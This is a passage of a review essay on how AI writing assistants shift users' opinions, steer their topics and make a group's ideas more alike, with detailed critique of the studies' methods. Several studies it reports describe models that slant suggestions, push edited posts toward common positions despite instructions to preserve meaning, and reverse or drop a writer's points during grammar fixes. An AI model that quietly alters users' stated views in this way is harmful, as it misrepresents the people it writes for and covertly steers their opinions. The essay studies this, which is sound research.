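In March 2026 several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published two further experiments in *Science Advances*, with 2,582 people in total. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, and some had GPT-3.5 suggestions of about 24 words that all favoured testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without the tool. Everyone then gave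 an opinion on testing, among questions on unrelated topics to hide the purpose of the study.

People who wrote with the autocomplete ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Seeing the arguments in a list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone can't account for the whole shift. On the scale, 1 meant no, 3 meant not sure and 5 meant yes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. An average shift of half a point could therefore mean that half the participants moved one step, or that one in eight moved from no to yes.

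To get a better baseline, the researchers in the second experiment asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 made liberal suggestions on some topics and conservative ones on others. The opinions of people who wrote with the assistant moved towards the positions it suggested, while the opinions of people who wrote alone did not change.

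The size of such effects varies with the subject. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments in which people worked with an AI to write stories about their own lives under different policies. Compared with writing about something unrelated, writing these stories shifted attitudes on satellite cybersecurity by 0.67 standard deviations, but attitudes on science funding by only 0.10, which was too small to distinguish from chance. The shift may have been larger for satellite cybersecurity because few people had a firm view on it to begin with.

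In the *Science Advances* experiments, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text. Because these participants chose whether to accept suggestions, they may differ from the people who wrote alone. In the 2023 experiment, however, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If the same happened here, those who refused everything started out further from the assistant's position, which would hide a shift rather than create the appearance of one.

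The researchers told some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others straight afterwards, but both groups' opinions shifted as much as those of people who were told nothing. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Warnings seem to work better in conversation. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), people who saw a general warning before talking to a persuasive chatbot were less susceptible to it. This may be because people recognise a chatbot's arguments as someone else's, so a warning tells them what to resist. Co-writing, Naaman said, "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

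Williams-Ceci offers three possible explanations for the shift. People may adjust their stated opinion to match what they have just written, or they may infer their opinion from it. The third is *biased scanning*, in which the assistant's viewpoint becomes easier to bring to mind. Only biased scanning directly concerns which ideas come to mind, and so which options people consider. The experiments weren't designed to distinguish between the three explanations, and they measured only short-term effects.

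### Tools that edit a finished text

An editing tool can shift the position an author has already taken in a text. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, a study from the University of Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute. They asked nine language models to turn human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics into improved social media posts while preserving the original voice and meaning. They scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing its embedding with those of human texts on either side.

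The models pushed posts in similar directions. *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a summary by the same team (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), lists gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism among the positions that gained support, and atheism and the death penalty among those that lost it. The main analysis kept only rewrites that stayed on the author's side, so these are changes in strength rather than reversals. A model's stated opinion is only a rough guide to how it will edit. The correlation between the two was 0.41, and the models expressed a favourable opinion of atheism but made posts less supportive of it.

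A small push to each post might not matter if it stopped there. To find out whether it would spread, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of social influence:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ is person *i*'s opinion, between 0 and 1. At each step it becomes a mixture of the person's original opinion and the opinions that others appear to hold. λᵢ is how stubborn the person is, Wᵢⱼ is how much person *j* influences them, and f is what the AI does to an opinion on its way from writer to reader. In the simplest version, f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν, which pulls every opinion a little towards ν, the position that the AI leaves unchanged. If everyone is equally stubborn and friends influence each other equally, the AI eventually shifts the average opinion by

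(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

times the effect of a single round of editing.

Suppose the average opinion starts at 0.40, ν is 0.70 and m is 0.9. One round of AI editing raises the average by 0.03. The shift then grows because readers absorb part of each edited post and write posts of their own, which the AI edits again. If λ, which measures how stubborn people are, is 0.3, this feedback multiplies the rise by about 1.9, and the average ends up about 0.06 higher than it would have been without AI. If people are less stubborn and λ is 0.1, the factor is 4.7 and the rise is about 0.14.

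The researchers also ran simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, using the AI effect they had estimated from their editing experiment. The simulations included no data on real readers' opinions. When 60% of users had the AI edit their posts, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect, depending on the settings. This figure rests on the assumption that people keep adjusting to what they read and never discount a post because an AI polished it.

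### More neutral essays

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found a different change, a shift toward neutrality. They asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five had to write without AI, while the other 55 could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Of the 55, 28 used it lightly or not at all, and the rest had it generate much of their essay. GPT-4o then classified each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been.

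The experiment randomly assigned access to the AI, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong view about money and happiness may be more likely to let the AI write their essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. Light users' essays resembled those of people without AI, which could mean that light use is harmless or that the people who chose it had more to say. Comparing all 55 participants who had access with the 45 who did not would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of having access to AI rather than of relying on it.

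The same researchers ran a second test in which nobody chose how much AI to use. They used 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revised the same drafts with the same feedback. The students' revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in a common direction, even when the instruction was to correct only the grammar. One student had written that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku's grammar edit kept the conclusion but reversed the reason, so that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits.

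### Why the rewriting studies disagree

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, found that rewriting leaves the content of a text largely unchanged. The study analysed more than 880,000 texts, including about 778,000 Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts used to track writing over time. After the launch of ChatGPT, texts of each kind became more alike in the complexity of their writing. This part of the study is observational. The trend in the abstracts had begun before ChatGPT, and among the news articles the amount of AI-written text did not reliably predict the decline in variation.

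In a controlled test, researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite texts written before ChatGPT's release. The variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50%, except in one of the twelve reported combinations of model, instruction and text type, where it rose. 87% of the rewritten texts scored above 0.95 for similarity to their originals. The researchers concluded that the models preserve core content and homogenise style.

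Much of the disagreement with Abdulhai and colleagues comes from how each team measured content. Sourati and colleagues compared each text with its rewrite, while Abdulhai and colleagues measured the direction in which a whole set of essays shifted. Small changes can leave each pair very similar and still shift the whole set if they all point the same way. Sourati and colleagues' own data contain such a shift. A classifier trained to predict authors' politics labelled rewritten texts, including texts by Republicans, as the work of Democrats more often than it should have.

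Whether a study finds that content survives polishing also depends on how it measures content. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, had four models polish thousands of messages and tested what other language models could still recover from them. For every tenth of a message that was rewritten, these readers lost 9.7% of the information about how hostile the writer was, but less than 1% of the information about the topic. A study that checks only the topic will therefore find that content survives, but topic is a very coarse measure. In one example, "some drunk moron will start another one soon" became "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The topic is the same, but the polished version leaves out the drunk person, a detail that could help a reader looking for ways to prevent the next incident.

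Some texts also express no opinion that a model could change. One of Sourati and colleagues' examples is a story about someone strapped to a wooden chair, whereas student essays about self-driving cars argue for a position. Models also differ in how much they rewrite. Given the same request to polish a message, one model in Chen and Chen's study changed 10% of the words and another changed 36%.

The models' instructions explain less of the distortion than one might expect. Tsirtsis and colleagues told their models to preserve meaning, but the output was still slanted. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) added a 113-word instruction to preserve the writer's stance, but it made no significant difference to how extreme the writer seemed. Instructions that add a slant can have a much larger effect. Tsirtsis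 and colleagues recreated a feature on X in which the AI model Grok explains posts, and found that it backed pro-life posts more often than pro-choice ones. When they removed a single guideline, which asked for insights "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

Giving an AI model more of a user's own writing reduces distortion of their opinions more than telling the model to be careful does. Röttger and colleagues had 1,501 British adults rate their agreement with political propositions, list their reasons and write a paragraph. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced a paragraph from one of these, which the participants could edit. Readers who didn't know which paragraphs involved AI rated the writers of the AI-assisted ones as 4.5 points out of 100 more extreme in their opinions and 7.8 points more confident. Across 20 measures, the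 average distortion was 10.5 points when the model had only a rating and 4.8 when it rewrote a full paragraph.

Röttger and colleagues found that paragraphs became more extreme, while Abdulhai and colleagues found that essays became more neutral. Participants in the first study had told the model where they stood, whereas some in the second asked for a whole essay on a general question. Models probably strengthen a position when the writer supplies one and write a balanced essay when the writer doesn't. A direct test would give the same writers the same question and have them tell the model their position in only one condition.

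### From opinions to options

None of these studies shows that an assistant made anyone overlook an alternative. Suppose a writer would think of four arguments against standardised testing on her own, and her assistant suggests a strong argument in favour. She might weigh it against her own four and end up unsure, with five arguments in mind. Or she might spend the rest of her time on it, remember only one of her own, and end up equally unsure with two. Her survey answer would be the same in both cases, so it wouldn't show whether the assistant had widened or narrowed her view.

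Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that suggestions may have led people to think of benefits or drawbacks they would not have considered otherwise. They doubt that new arguments explain the whole effect, because the assistant influenced people from their first sentence onwards instead of gradually persuading them. But writers could still have picked up new arguments without being persuaded by them.

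The survey questions also name only one option each, so someone asked whether the death penalty should be illegal can't mention a moratorium on executions. The judges' labels are similarly limited, since five sentences on cyberbullying and five sentences on five different harms would all count as arguing that social media is bad. The posts contain more information than the answers or labels, and Bhat and colleagues later analysed the topics in the 2023 logs.

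Slanted assistants might narrow people's options more than ordinary assistants do, because they keep returning to the same side, but they could also widen them. People who wrote alone in the 2023 experiment were slightly critical of social media overall, so an assistant that kept suggesting benefits may have added something that many of them would have left out. We can't infer much from either possibility about an ordinary assistant that suggests the most familiar answer.

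There is still some reason to suspect that the opinion shift is linked to users considering fewer options. If biased scanning explains the shift, the assistant's viewpoint came to mind more easily. That could make related ideas harder to recall, an effect called part-list cueing. The people whose opinions moved most would then also have thought of fewer alternatives. Future experiments could test this by asking participants to list options after the opinion survey, so that making the list couldn't affect their survey answers.

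An AI revision can also remove points from a text without changing the opinion it expresses. One student in Abdulhai and colleagues' collection listed four benefits of self-driving cars and four objections, then concluded in favour of the cars. GPT-5 mini's revision kept the conclusion and all four benefits, but reduced the objections to a remark that the technology is imperfect and needs development and regulation. The learning curve and the losses to other industries disappeared. Rating both versions on a scale for or against self-driving cars would barely show the change. The student had obviously thought of the objections, so the revision narrowed the range of points for readers. The researchers picked this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often the problem happens.

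### A wider view or a flatter one

A neutral essay might set out several positions fairly or avoid taking any, and labels of for, against and neutral can't distinguish the two. People also write neutrally without AI. In the 2023 experiment, people writing alone argued that social media is both good and bad in about 28% of their sentences. A neutral answer can be sensible, such as saying that money leads to happiness up to a point.

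The evidence suggests that opinions vary less across the group when people rely heavily on AI. When Abdulhai and colleagues mapped the essays by meaning, heavy users' essays clustered tightly, while essays written without AI were widely spread. Heavy users' essays also had about half as many pronouns, a sign that they were writing less in the first person. Essays written without AI relied more on personal experience, which differs from one writer to the next.

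The evidence is less clear for individual writers. Heavy users' essays drew more on statistics and expert opinion, which people without AI rarely cited, so some may have contained considerations their writers would never have reached alone. But *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how language models rewrite arguments, found that rewritten texts had a more neutral tone and far fewer premises (statements that support a conclusion). However, it counted premises by the sentence, and the models also merged sentences, so two reasons joined by "and" could count as one. Settling the question for the money essays would require counting the separate considerations in each one.

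An essay may include many considerations that its author doesn't have in mind. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult factual questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People who had that advice almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They were right about a third as often as people without AI, and nearly twice as confident. Policy questions don't have one right answer as these factual questions did, but the result is still a reason not to treat a balanced text as evidence of an open mind. Someone who submits an even-handed essay from a chat assistant may be less inclined to keep looking for alternatives than someone who wrote a one-sided essay and knows that it leaves things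 out.

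## How suggestions take the place of the writer's own search for ideas

Researchers have to study writing as it happens to find out how an assistant affects a writer's search for ideas. In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes published a model of composing that still influences the field. In this model, a writer searches her memory using the topic and the intended readers. She puts some of the ideas she finds into words and judges the result, which may lead her to search again. The tenant writing about rents might think of the empty block on her street, then of a tax on empty flats, and only then of how to propose it to the council.

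In *Modeling and Remodeling Writing*, Hayes later revised the model, partly to add working memory, the small amount of material a person can hold in mind at once. A half-formed idea has to stay in working memory until the writer finds words for it. If she reads a sentence that appears on the screen before then, it competes with her idea for the same space.

### What writers do when a suggestion appears

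Bhat and colleagues argue that inline suggestions change the order of these steps. In what they call *reactive writing*, the writer first judges a suggested sentence, then searches her memory for something to add to it or say against it. They developed this account from interviews with 19 people in the United States and Britain who had written about whether social media is good for society, each with an assistant instructed to take one side. Right after writing, the participants watched a replay of their session, including every suggestion, while an interviewer paused it to ask what they had been thinking.

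The first step is *attention capture*. The software offers a suggestion when the writer stops typing, whether the writer has run out of ideas or is in the middle of one. One participant was still framing a sentence when a suggestion appeared. Another, a trained writer, said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence", and tried typing faster to keep the suggestions away. Better timing might reduce the problem. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), people used an assistant that offered unprompted help for a week, and they found the timing good when the help matched what they were trying to do then.

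In *agreement-governed inclusion*, participants mostly judged a suggestion by whether they agreed with it, which is a much easier standard to meet than whether it was what they had wanted to say. People agree with many statements they would never have thought of making. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another noticed that the suggestions had led them to think less about the advantages. Participants could also become less strict during a session. One read the first few suggestions in full, came to trust them, and then started accepting them without reading to the end.

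The last step is *post-hoc personalisation*, in which writers make the suggestion their own. A participant who accepted a sentence about social media connecting people around the world found it too generic, so they explained it with a personal experience. They also deleted "overall" from a suggestion that social media is, overall, good for society, because they weren't sure that the benefits outweighed the harms. The experience and the doubt were the writer's, but the suggestions had determined what they were about. This may be why participants felt in control. One thought that having rejected some suggestions proved they hadn't been influenced. Participants could reject or edit anything they saw, but they couldn't control which ideas the assistant showed them.

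Even a rejected suggestion could determine what a participant wrote about. One participant disliked how positive the suggestions were and argued against them. Another wrote negatively about the topic of a suggestion. Similarly, the tenant might reject a sentence about building permits but spend a paragraph explaining why permits won't help her, instead of looking for other remedies.

The interviews give better evidence of ideas gained than of ideas lost, because people can't report ideas that never came to mind. One participant said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech without the assistant, so it widened their range, at least on that point. A few described a loss, including one who had planned to cover the benefits of social media and another who would have given a different reason why it is harmful. Some of the planned questions also invited participants to credit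 the assistant, for example by asking them to point out similarities between a suggestion and the sentence they wrote next. Because the researchers interviewed only people who had used the assistant, the interviews can't show how often people writing alone abandon a plan halfway through.

### Time and topics in the logs

Bhat and colleagues looked for the same pattern on a larger scale in logs from the 2023 experiment on social media. They removed incomplete recordings and outliers, which left 1,291 sessions, 462 of them by people writing alone.

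People with an assistant got about 31% of their text from it but took only about 7.5% less time to write, roughly 249 seconds instead of 269. Suggestions were on their screens for about 110 seconds. The researchers estimated by simulation that suggestions would have been on screen for 72 seconds for the people writing alone. They conclude that people with an assistant spent at least the difference, around 40 seconds, evaluating suggestions.

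Participants probably spent some of those 40 seconds on other things, since Jakesch and colleagues report that the software revealed each suggestion letter by letter and that participants accepted it a word at a time. The significance tests for the time saved also need checking, because they list 1,512 degrees of freedom, a number that should be slightly smaller than the number of sessions. Time spent reading suggestions is only a sign that writers had less time to search for their own ideas, because they might not have used those seconds to search anyway.

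GPT-3.5 proposed topic labels for a sample of the sentences and suggestions, and the researchers grouped these into 20 topics, such as addiction, privacy and mental health. GPT-4o then labelled the text. The odds that participants wrote about a topic were 3.97 times as high if they saw at least one suggestion on it. When only text that participants typed themselves was counted, the odds were 1.65 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. So if 20% of people who saw no suggestion about loneliness wrote about it, about 50% of those who saw one would do so. If 20% of people who saw no suggestion typed something about loneliness themselves, about 29% of those who saw one would do so.

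These figures don't isolate the effect of the suggestions, because the model continues whatever the writer has typed. Someone who begins "My niece was bullied on Instagram" will probably get a suggestion about bullying, but would have written about bullying anyway. Jakesch and colleagues' hidden instructions kept the model on its assigned side but didn't specify a topic, so writers could still steer the topic of the suggestions.

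Because the analysis adds up suggestions and text over the whole session, it treats a suggestion that introduced bullying the same as one that appeared after the writer had brought it up. Looking only at self-written text doesn't solve this, since the model's suggestions were based partly on that text.

Two other things could produce the same association. First, keeping in touch with friends is an obvious topic for both people and models, and the calculation doesn't adjust for how common each topic is. Second, people who write longer essays tend to pause more often, see more suggestions and cover more topics. A better analysis would use the timestamps in the logs to find topics that first appeared in the assistant's suggestions, then check how often people writing alone reached those topics by the same point in their essays.

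### What random assignment adds

Jakesch and colleagues assigned the assistants at random, so comparing the groups avoids these problems. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their text to addiction, bullying and loneliness, while people with the favourable one devoted more to global connections, friends and family. Addiction and distraction, for example, accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' final text.

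The comparison with people writing alone is less reliable. Bhat and colleagues removed about 17% of the aided sessions but only 9% of the unaided ones when cleaning the data, so the remaining groups may differ in ways the original groups did not. They also divided aided text at each pause and unaided text at each full stop, which could affect how many topics GPT-4o found. Neither problem affects the comparison between the two assistants, which lost almost equal shares of their sessions. That comparison is strong evidence that suggestions change what people write about.

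A larger share of text about addiction doesn't show that people write about fewer topics. Topic shares add up to 100%, so when one grows, others must shrink. People could still be mentioning every topic they would have mentioned without the assistant, but writing less about some of them.

A smaller experiment found that an assistant can influence topics without taking sides in an argument. Poddar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation*, asked 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality website. They had trained three versions of GPT-2 on Airbnb hosts' profiles, so that one mostly suggested text about hobbies, one about work and one about hosting guests. They assigned the versions at random and analysed 192 of the profiles:

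| Average number of words about | Hobbies version | Work version | Hosting version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

The effect on hosting was weaker, probably because the task already called for writing about hosting. Accepted text doesn't seem to explain the rest. In a regression that controlled for the number of words accepted, users of the hobbies version still wrote about ten more words on hobbies than users of the work version. This is better evidence that suggestions influence what people write themselves than the figure of 1.65 is, although participants chose how much to accept. The two researchers who coded the topics also knew which version each person had used, which could have biased their decisions.

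People in this experiment who had the hobbies version wrote less than half as much about their work as people with the work version. Because nobody wrote without an assistant, we can't tell whether the hobbies version reduced what people wrote about work or the work version added details they would normally leave out.

### Did aided writers cover fewer topics?

Bhat and colleagues also conclude that people with an assistant wrote about a narrower range of topics. Of their claims, this one bears most directly on whether writers consider fewer options, and the evidence for it is a scatter plot. The researchers converted the text into embeddings and used t-SNE to plot them in two dimensions. Sentences by people writing alone covered the whole plot, while those written with the critical assistant gathered on the left and those written with the favourable one gathered on the right.

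The width of a group on such a plot is a poor guide to how varied it is. As *t-viSNE* (2020) notes, t-SNE aims to preserve neighbourhoods and not distances. It starts by giving each pair of points a score for how likely they are to be neighbours:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

Here dᵢⱼ is the distance between points *i* and *j* in the original data, σᵢ sets the size of the neighbourhood around point *i*, and the sum covers all the other points. The method then looks for an arrangement on the page that gives similar scores. If every squared distance grows by the same amount, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink by the same factor, so the scores stay the same.

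Suppose a sentence has one neighbour at a distance of 1 and another at a distance of 2. Adding 100 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 4 to 101 and 104, which correspond to distances of about 10.05 and 10.20. The second neighbour was twice as far away as the first and is now only 1.5% farther, but the t-SNE plot won't change if all the other squared distances also grow by 100. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, use this property to prove that a plot with clearly separated clusters can come from data with almost no separation.

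They also prove that t-SNE can't place one point far away from all the others, however unusual it is. In their experiments, distant outliers often ended up inside ordinary clusters. This is a serious drawback for a study of lost options, because an idea that only one person had could appear among everyone else's.

The plot is more useful as evidence that the two assistants led people to different topics, since this conclusion depends mainly on which sentences are neighbours. The conclusion also agrees with the topic shares.

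The assistants' instructions would affect the comparison even if the map showed distances perfectly. People writing alone argued both for and against social media, while each assistant had instructions to argue for one side. If the map places sentences about harms on the left and sentences about benefits on the right, each aided group will look narrower than the unaided group simply because of those instructions, even though the two aided groups together cover both sides. An ordinary assistant has no assigned side, so it might not narrow people's topics in this way. The GPT-3 model behind these assistants is also several generations old.

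Bhat and colleagues could have tested the claim more directly with the labels they already had, by counting the topics in each essay and calculating the effective number of topics in equal-sized samples from each group. The logs are public, so other researchers could still do this. But the 20 topics are quite broad. "Online oversight and regulation" could include an age limit, a tax on advertising and the break-up of a large company, which are three different options. The researchers also discarded any text that didn't fit their topics. They estimate that text about specific topics missing from their list made up only 4.7% of the dataset, but the rarest ideas would be in that text.

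### Why a suggestion might end the search

Several well-known psychological effects could explain why a writer stops looking for ideas once a suggestion appears. Bhat and colleagues mention the *default effect*, the tendency to stay with an option that is already in place. One participant described the suggestions as "more like a default". They are a fairly weak default, however, because an inline suggestion disappears if the writer keeps typing, whereas a pre-ticked box stays ticked until someone unticks it.

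A better fit is *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one. Several participants said that judging a sentence took less effort than thinking of one. If the tenant wants one good remedy for her letter and the screen already shows one, she has little reason to keep searching. Stopping there would be a reasonable way to save effort, as Hauser and Wernerfelt's model of shopping implies, but she can't know what else she would have found.

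Good prose can also make an idea seem better than it is. Psychologists have found that people tend to rate things more highly when they are easy to process, an effect known as *processing fluency*. One participant admired the suggestions' vocabulary and construction, thought they sounded like the work of someone who had researched the topic, and began to believe them. *Self-persuasion* could then strengthen a writer's belief in a suggested point when she adds her own experience to it, since people are more influenced by arguments they produce or develop themselves.

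Bhat and colleagues take these explanations from research in other settings, and their study doesn't distinguish between them. That would require changing one feature of the assistant at a time. Showing three suggestions at once should weaken the effect if defaults are responsible, and expressing the same idea in clumsy prose should weaken it if fluency is responsible.

Self-persuasion has come closest to being tested with a writing assistant, though only for its effect on opinions. In the experiment on standardised testing that Dolan describes, people's opinions shifted more when they wrote with suggestions than when they read the same arguments in a list. Self-persuasion would predict this, but attention capture could also explain it, because the suggestions appeared while people were forming their sentences.

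### When a reminder blocks other memories

All of these effects concern what people do with a suggestion, but the suggestion itself may also make other ideas harder to remember. This possibility comes from experiments on part-list cueing, in which people typically study a list of words and later try to recall it. Those who get a few of the words as hints often recall fewer of the remaining words than those who get no hints. *Self-paced part-list cuing* describes this as a very robust effect that researchers have found repeatedly over five decades.

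*The Many Faces of Part-List Cuing* (Lehmer and Bäuml, 2018) reviews three explanations. The hints may keep coming to mind and block the other words, lead the brain to suppress them, or disrupt the order in which the person was going through the list. If a suggestion about permits affects the tenant in the same way, she might keep returning to permits, find the licensing scheme harder to recall, or lose a train of thought that was about to lead her to it.

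How long the loss lasts may depend on how the tenant learned about housing policy. When researchers retested people without the hints, those who had linked the words together while studying usually recovered the missing ones, but those who had learned them as separate items did not. By analogy, a tenant who knows how the remedies relate might think of licensing as soon as she closes the program, while one who has picked up scattered ideas from the news might not.

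Hints can also help. When people were tested 48 hours after studying, hints improved their memory for words they had learned as separate items. Lehmer and Bäuml suggest that hints bring back the context in which people learned the list, which helps more once that context has faded. People usually write from things they learned months or years ago, so suggestions might remind them of more than they block. But researchers have found that hints can impair recall of general knowledge as well as of recently studied lists. *Part-set cuing effects in spatial memory* notes that experiments have found both harm and benefit in each kind of memory, and that some used hints from outside the list. Those experiments are relevant because a suggestion may be something the writer has never heard of.

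These experiments used word lists and similar material, not writing assistants, so they can't show whether an assistant helps or harms a writer's recall overall. The closest parallel may be experiments on people who recall a list together. A group remembers more than any of its members would alone, but less than the same number of people who work separately and combine their answers. The leading explanation is that each person's answers disrupt the way the others search their memories. A writer with an assistant could likewise finish with more options than she would have found alone, while remembering fewer of her own. If other writers use the same assistant, it will give them all much the same options, though each may forget different ideas of their own.

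## Whether people who share an assistant produce fewer different ideas

Since 2023, studies of stories, essays and brainstorming tasks have usually found that AI assistants improve each person's work but make the work of the group more alike. If a hundred tenants write to the council with the same assistant, for example, each may send a better letter than they would have written alone, while the council receives fewer different proposals. Most of the studies compared finished texts, so their results mainly concern the range of ideas across a group.

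### The early experiments

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote alone, some could request one three-sentence story idea from GPT-4, and some could request up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had access to AI. Writers who could request up to five ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty than those who wrote alone, and 9.0% higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. Writers with low scores on a word-based test of creativity gained the most, while AI ideas made little difference to the ratings of the most creative writers.

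Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing the embedding of each story with the average embedding of the others in its group. On a scale of 0 to 100, access to one AI idea raised the average similarity score by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. The scores of stories written without AI spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases were 10.7% and 8.9% of the distance between the most and least typical of those stories. They compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers get a narrower choice of stories.

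Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, studied argumentative writing instead of fiction. They hired 38 experienced writers and collected 300 essays on ten questions, such as "What are the most important things students learn at school?" In each session, a writer produced one essay alone, one with GPT-3 (a base model), and one with InstructGPT (a post-trained version). The writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions they requested, and the models contributed about a third of the text.

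A language model summarised each essay in about seven key points, and a program grouped points with similar wording. At one setting, 94% of the points were distinct when people wrote alone, 93% when they used GPT-3 and 88% when they used InstructGPT. At a looser setting, which grouped more points together, the figures were 54%, 51% and 49%. Only the drop with InstructGPT was statistically significant, which fits the other evidence that post-training narrows what models offer. But the figure for GPT-3 was between the other two at every setting, so GPT-3 may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect.

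The text that writers typed themselves was as varied as before, and the loss of variety came from the text InstructGPT added. This counts against the idea that suggestions push writers' own thoughts in the same direction. Writers may still have left out some of their own points, because a model that supplies a third of a 300-word essay leaves less room for them.

Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, measured both ranges in one experiment. They analysed the ideas of 33 people, who used ChatGPT for two tasks and Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with prompts such as "Turn it upside down", for two others. The tasks included making a stuffed toy more fun to play with and imagining what would happen if gravity became very weak. Participants were given eight minutes per task and asked to list as many ideas as they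 could, preferably ones nobody else would think of.

| Average per person | With the cards | With ChatGPT | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of ideas | 7.3 | 8.4 | Yes |
| Categories of idea | 6.8 | 8.6 | Yes |
| Distance from the person's own average idea | 0.66 | 0.65 | No |
| Distance from the group's average idea | 0.28 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Ideas that nobody else had | 0.97 | 0.74 | No |

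People using ChatGPT covered 27% more categories, but the group's ideas became more similar. Anderson and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT gave different people similar ideas, rather than making any one person fixate on a narrow set. The users couldn't notice the similarity because they saw only their own lists.

The gain for individuals may depend on how they worked. About two-thirds of participants listed several ideas before they consulted ChatGPT. The instructions also gave everyone a reason to continue, which a tenant writing a letter doesn't have. No group in the experiment worked without help, so the cards may have either widened people's range or distracted them from the task.

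### The pooled evidence

*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a meta-analysis by Alwin de Rooij and Michael Mose Biskjaer, combines 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. On average, using AI increased similarity by 0.334 standard deviations, a small effect. If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread with and without AI, a random piece of AI-assisted work will score higher than a random piece of unaided work about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

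The result held when the researchers varied their analysis, and tests didn't suggest that publication bias explained it. These tests often miss publication bias when there are only a few studies, so they are reassuring but not conclusive.

The size of the effect depends on the task. In an earlier version of the analysis in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) found more convergence when people generated ideas within constraints than when they did open-ended exercises. *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) gives improving public transport as an example of a constrained task and listing uses for a paperclip as an open one. Constrained tasks may produce more convergence because a defined problem has fewer sensible answers, and a model will give the most familiar of them to nearly everyone. The tenant's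 question about rents is much more like the question about public transport, so the average across all tasks may understate the effect on policy ideas.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI, and that essays and artworks outside the laboratory have grown more similar since the tools became common. Both findings rest on a few studies. The second relies on comparing work from before and after the tools spread, so other changes over the same years could also explain it.

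The gap in diversity is larger when models work alone. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared people's ideas with those of GPT-3 and GPT-4 in five datasets. The models' ideas were more alike in all five, by 0.38 to 5.5 standard deviations. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* cites research in which essays by people added two to eight times as much to a collection's diversity as essays by GPT-4. These figures would apply to users only if they copied what the model wrote, but people choose among a model's ideas, change them and add their own.

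### As more people use the same assistant

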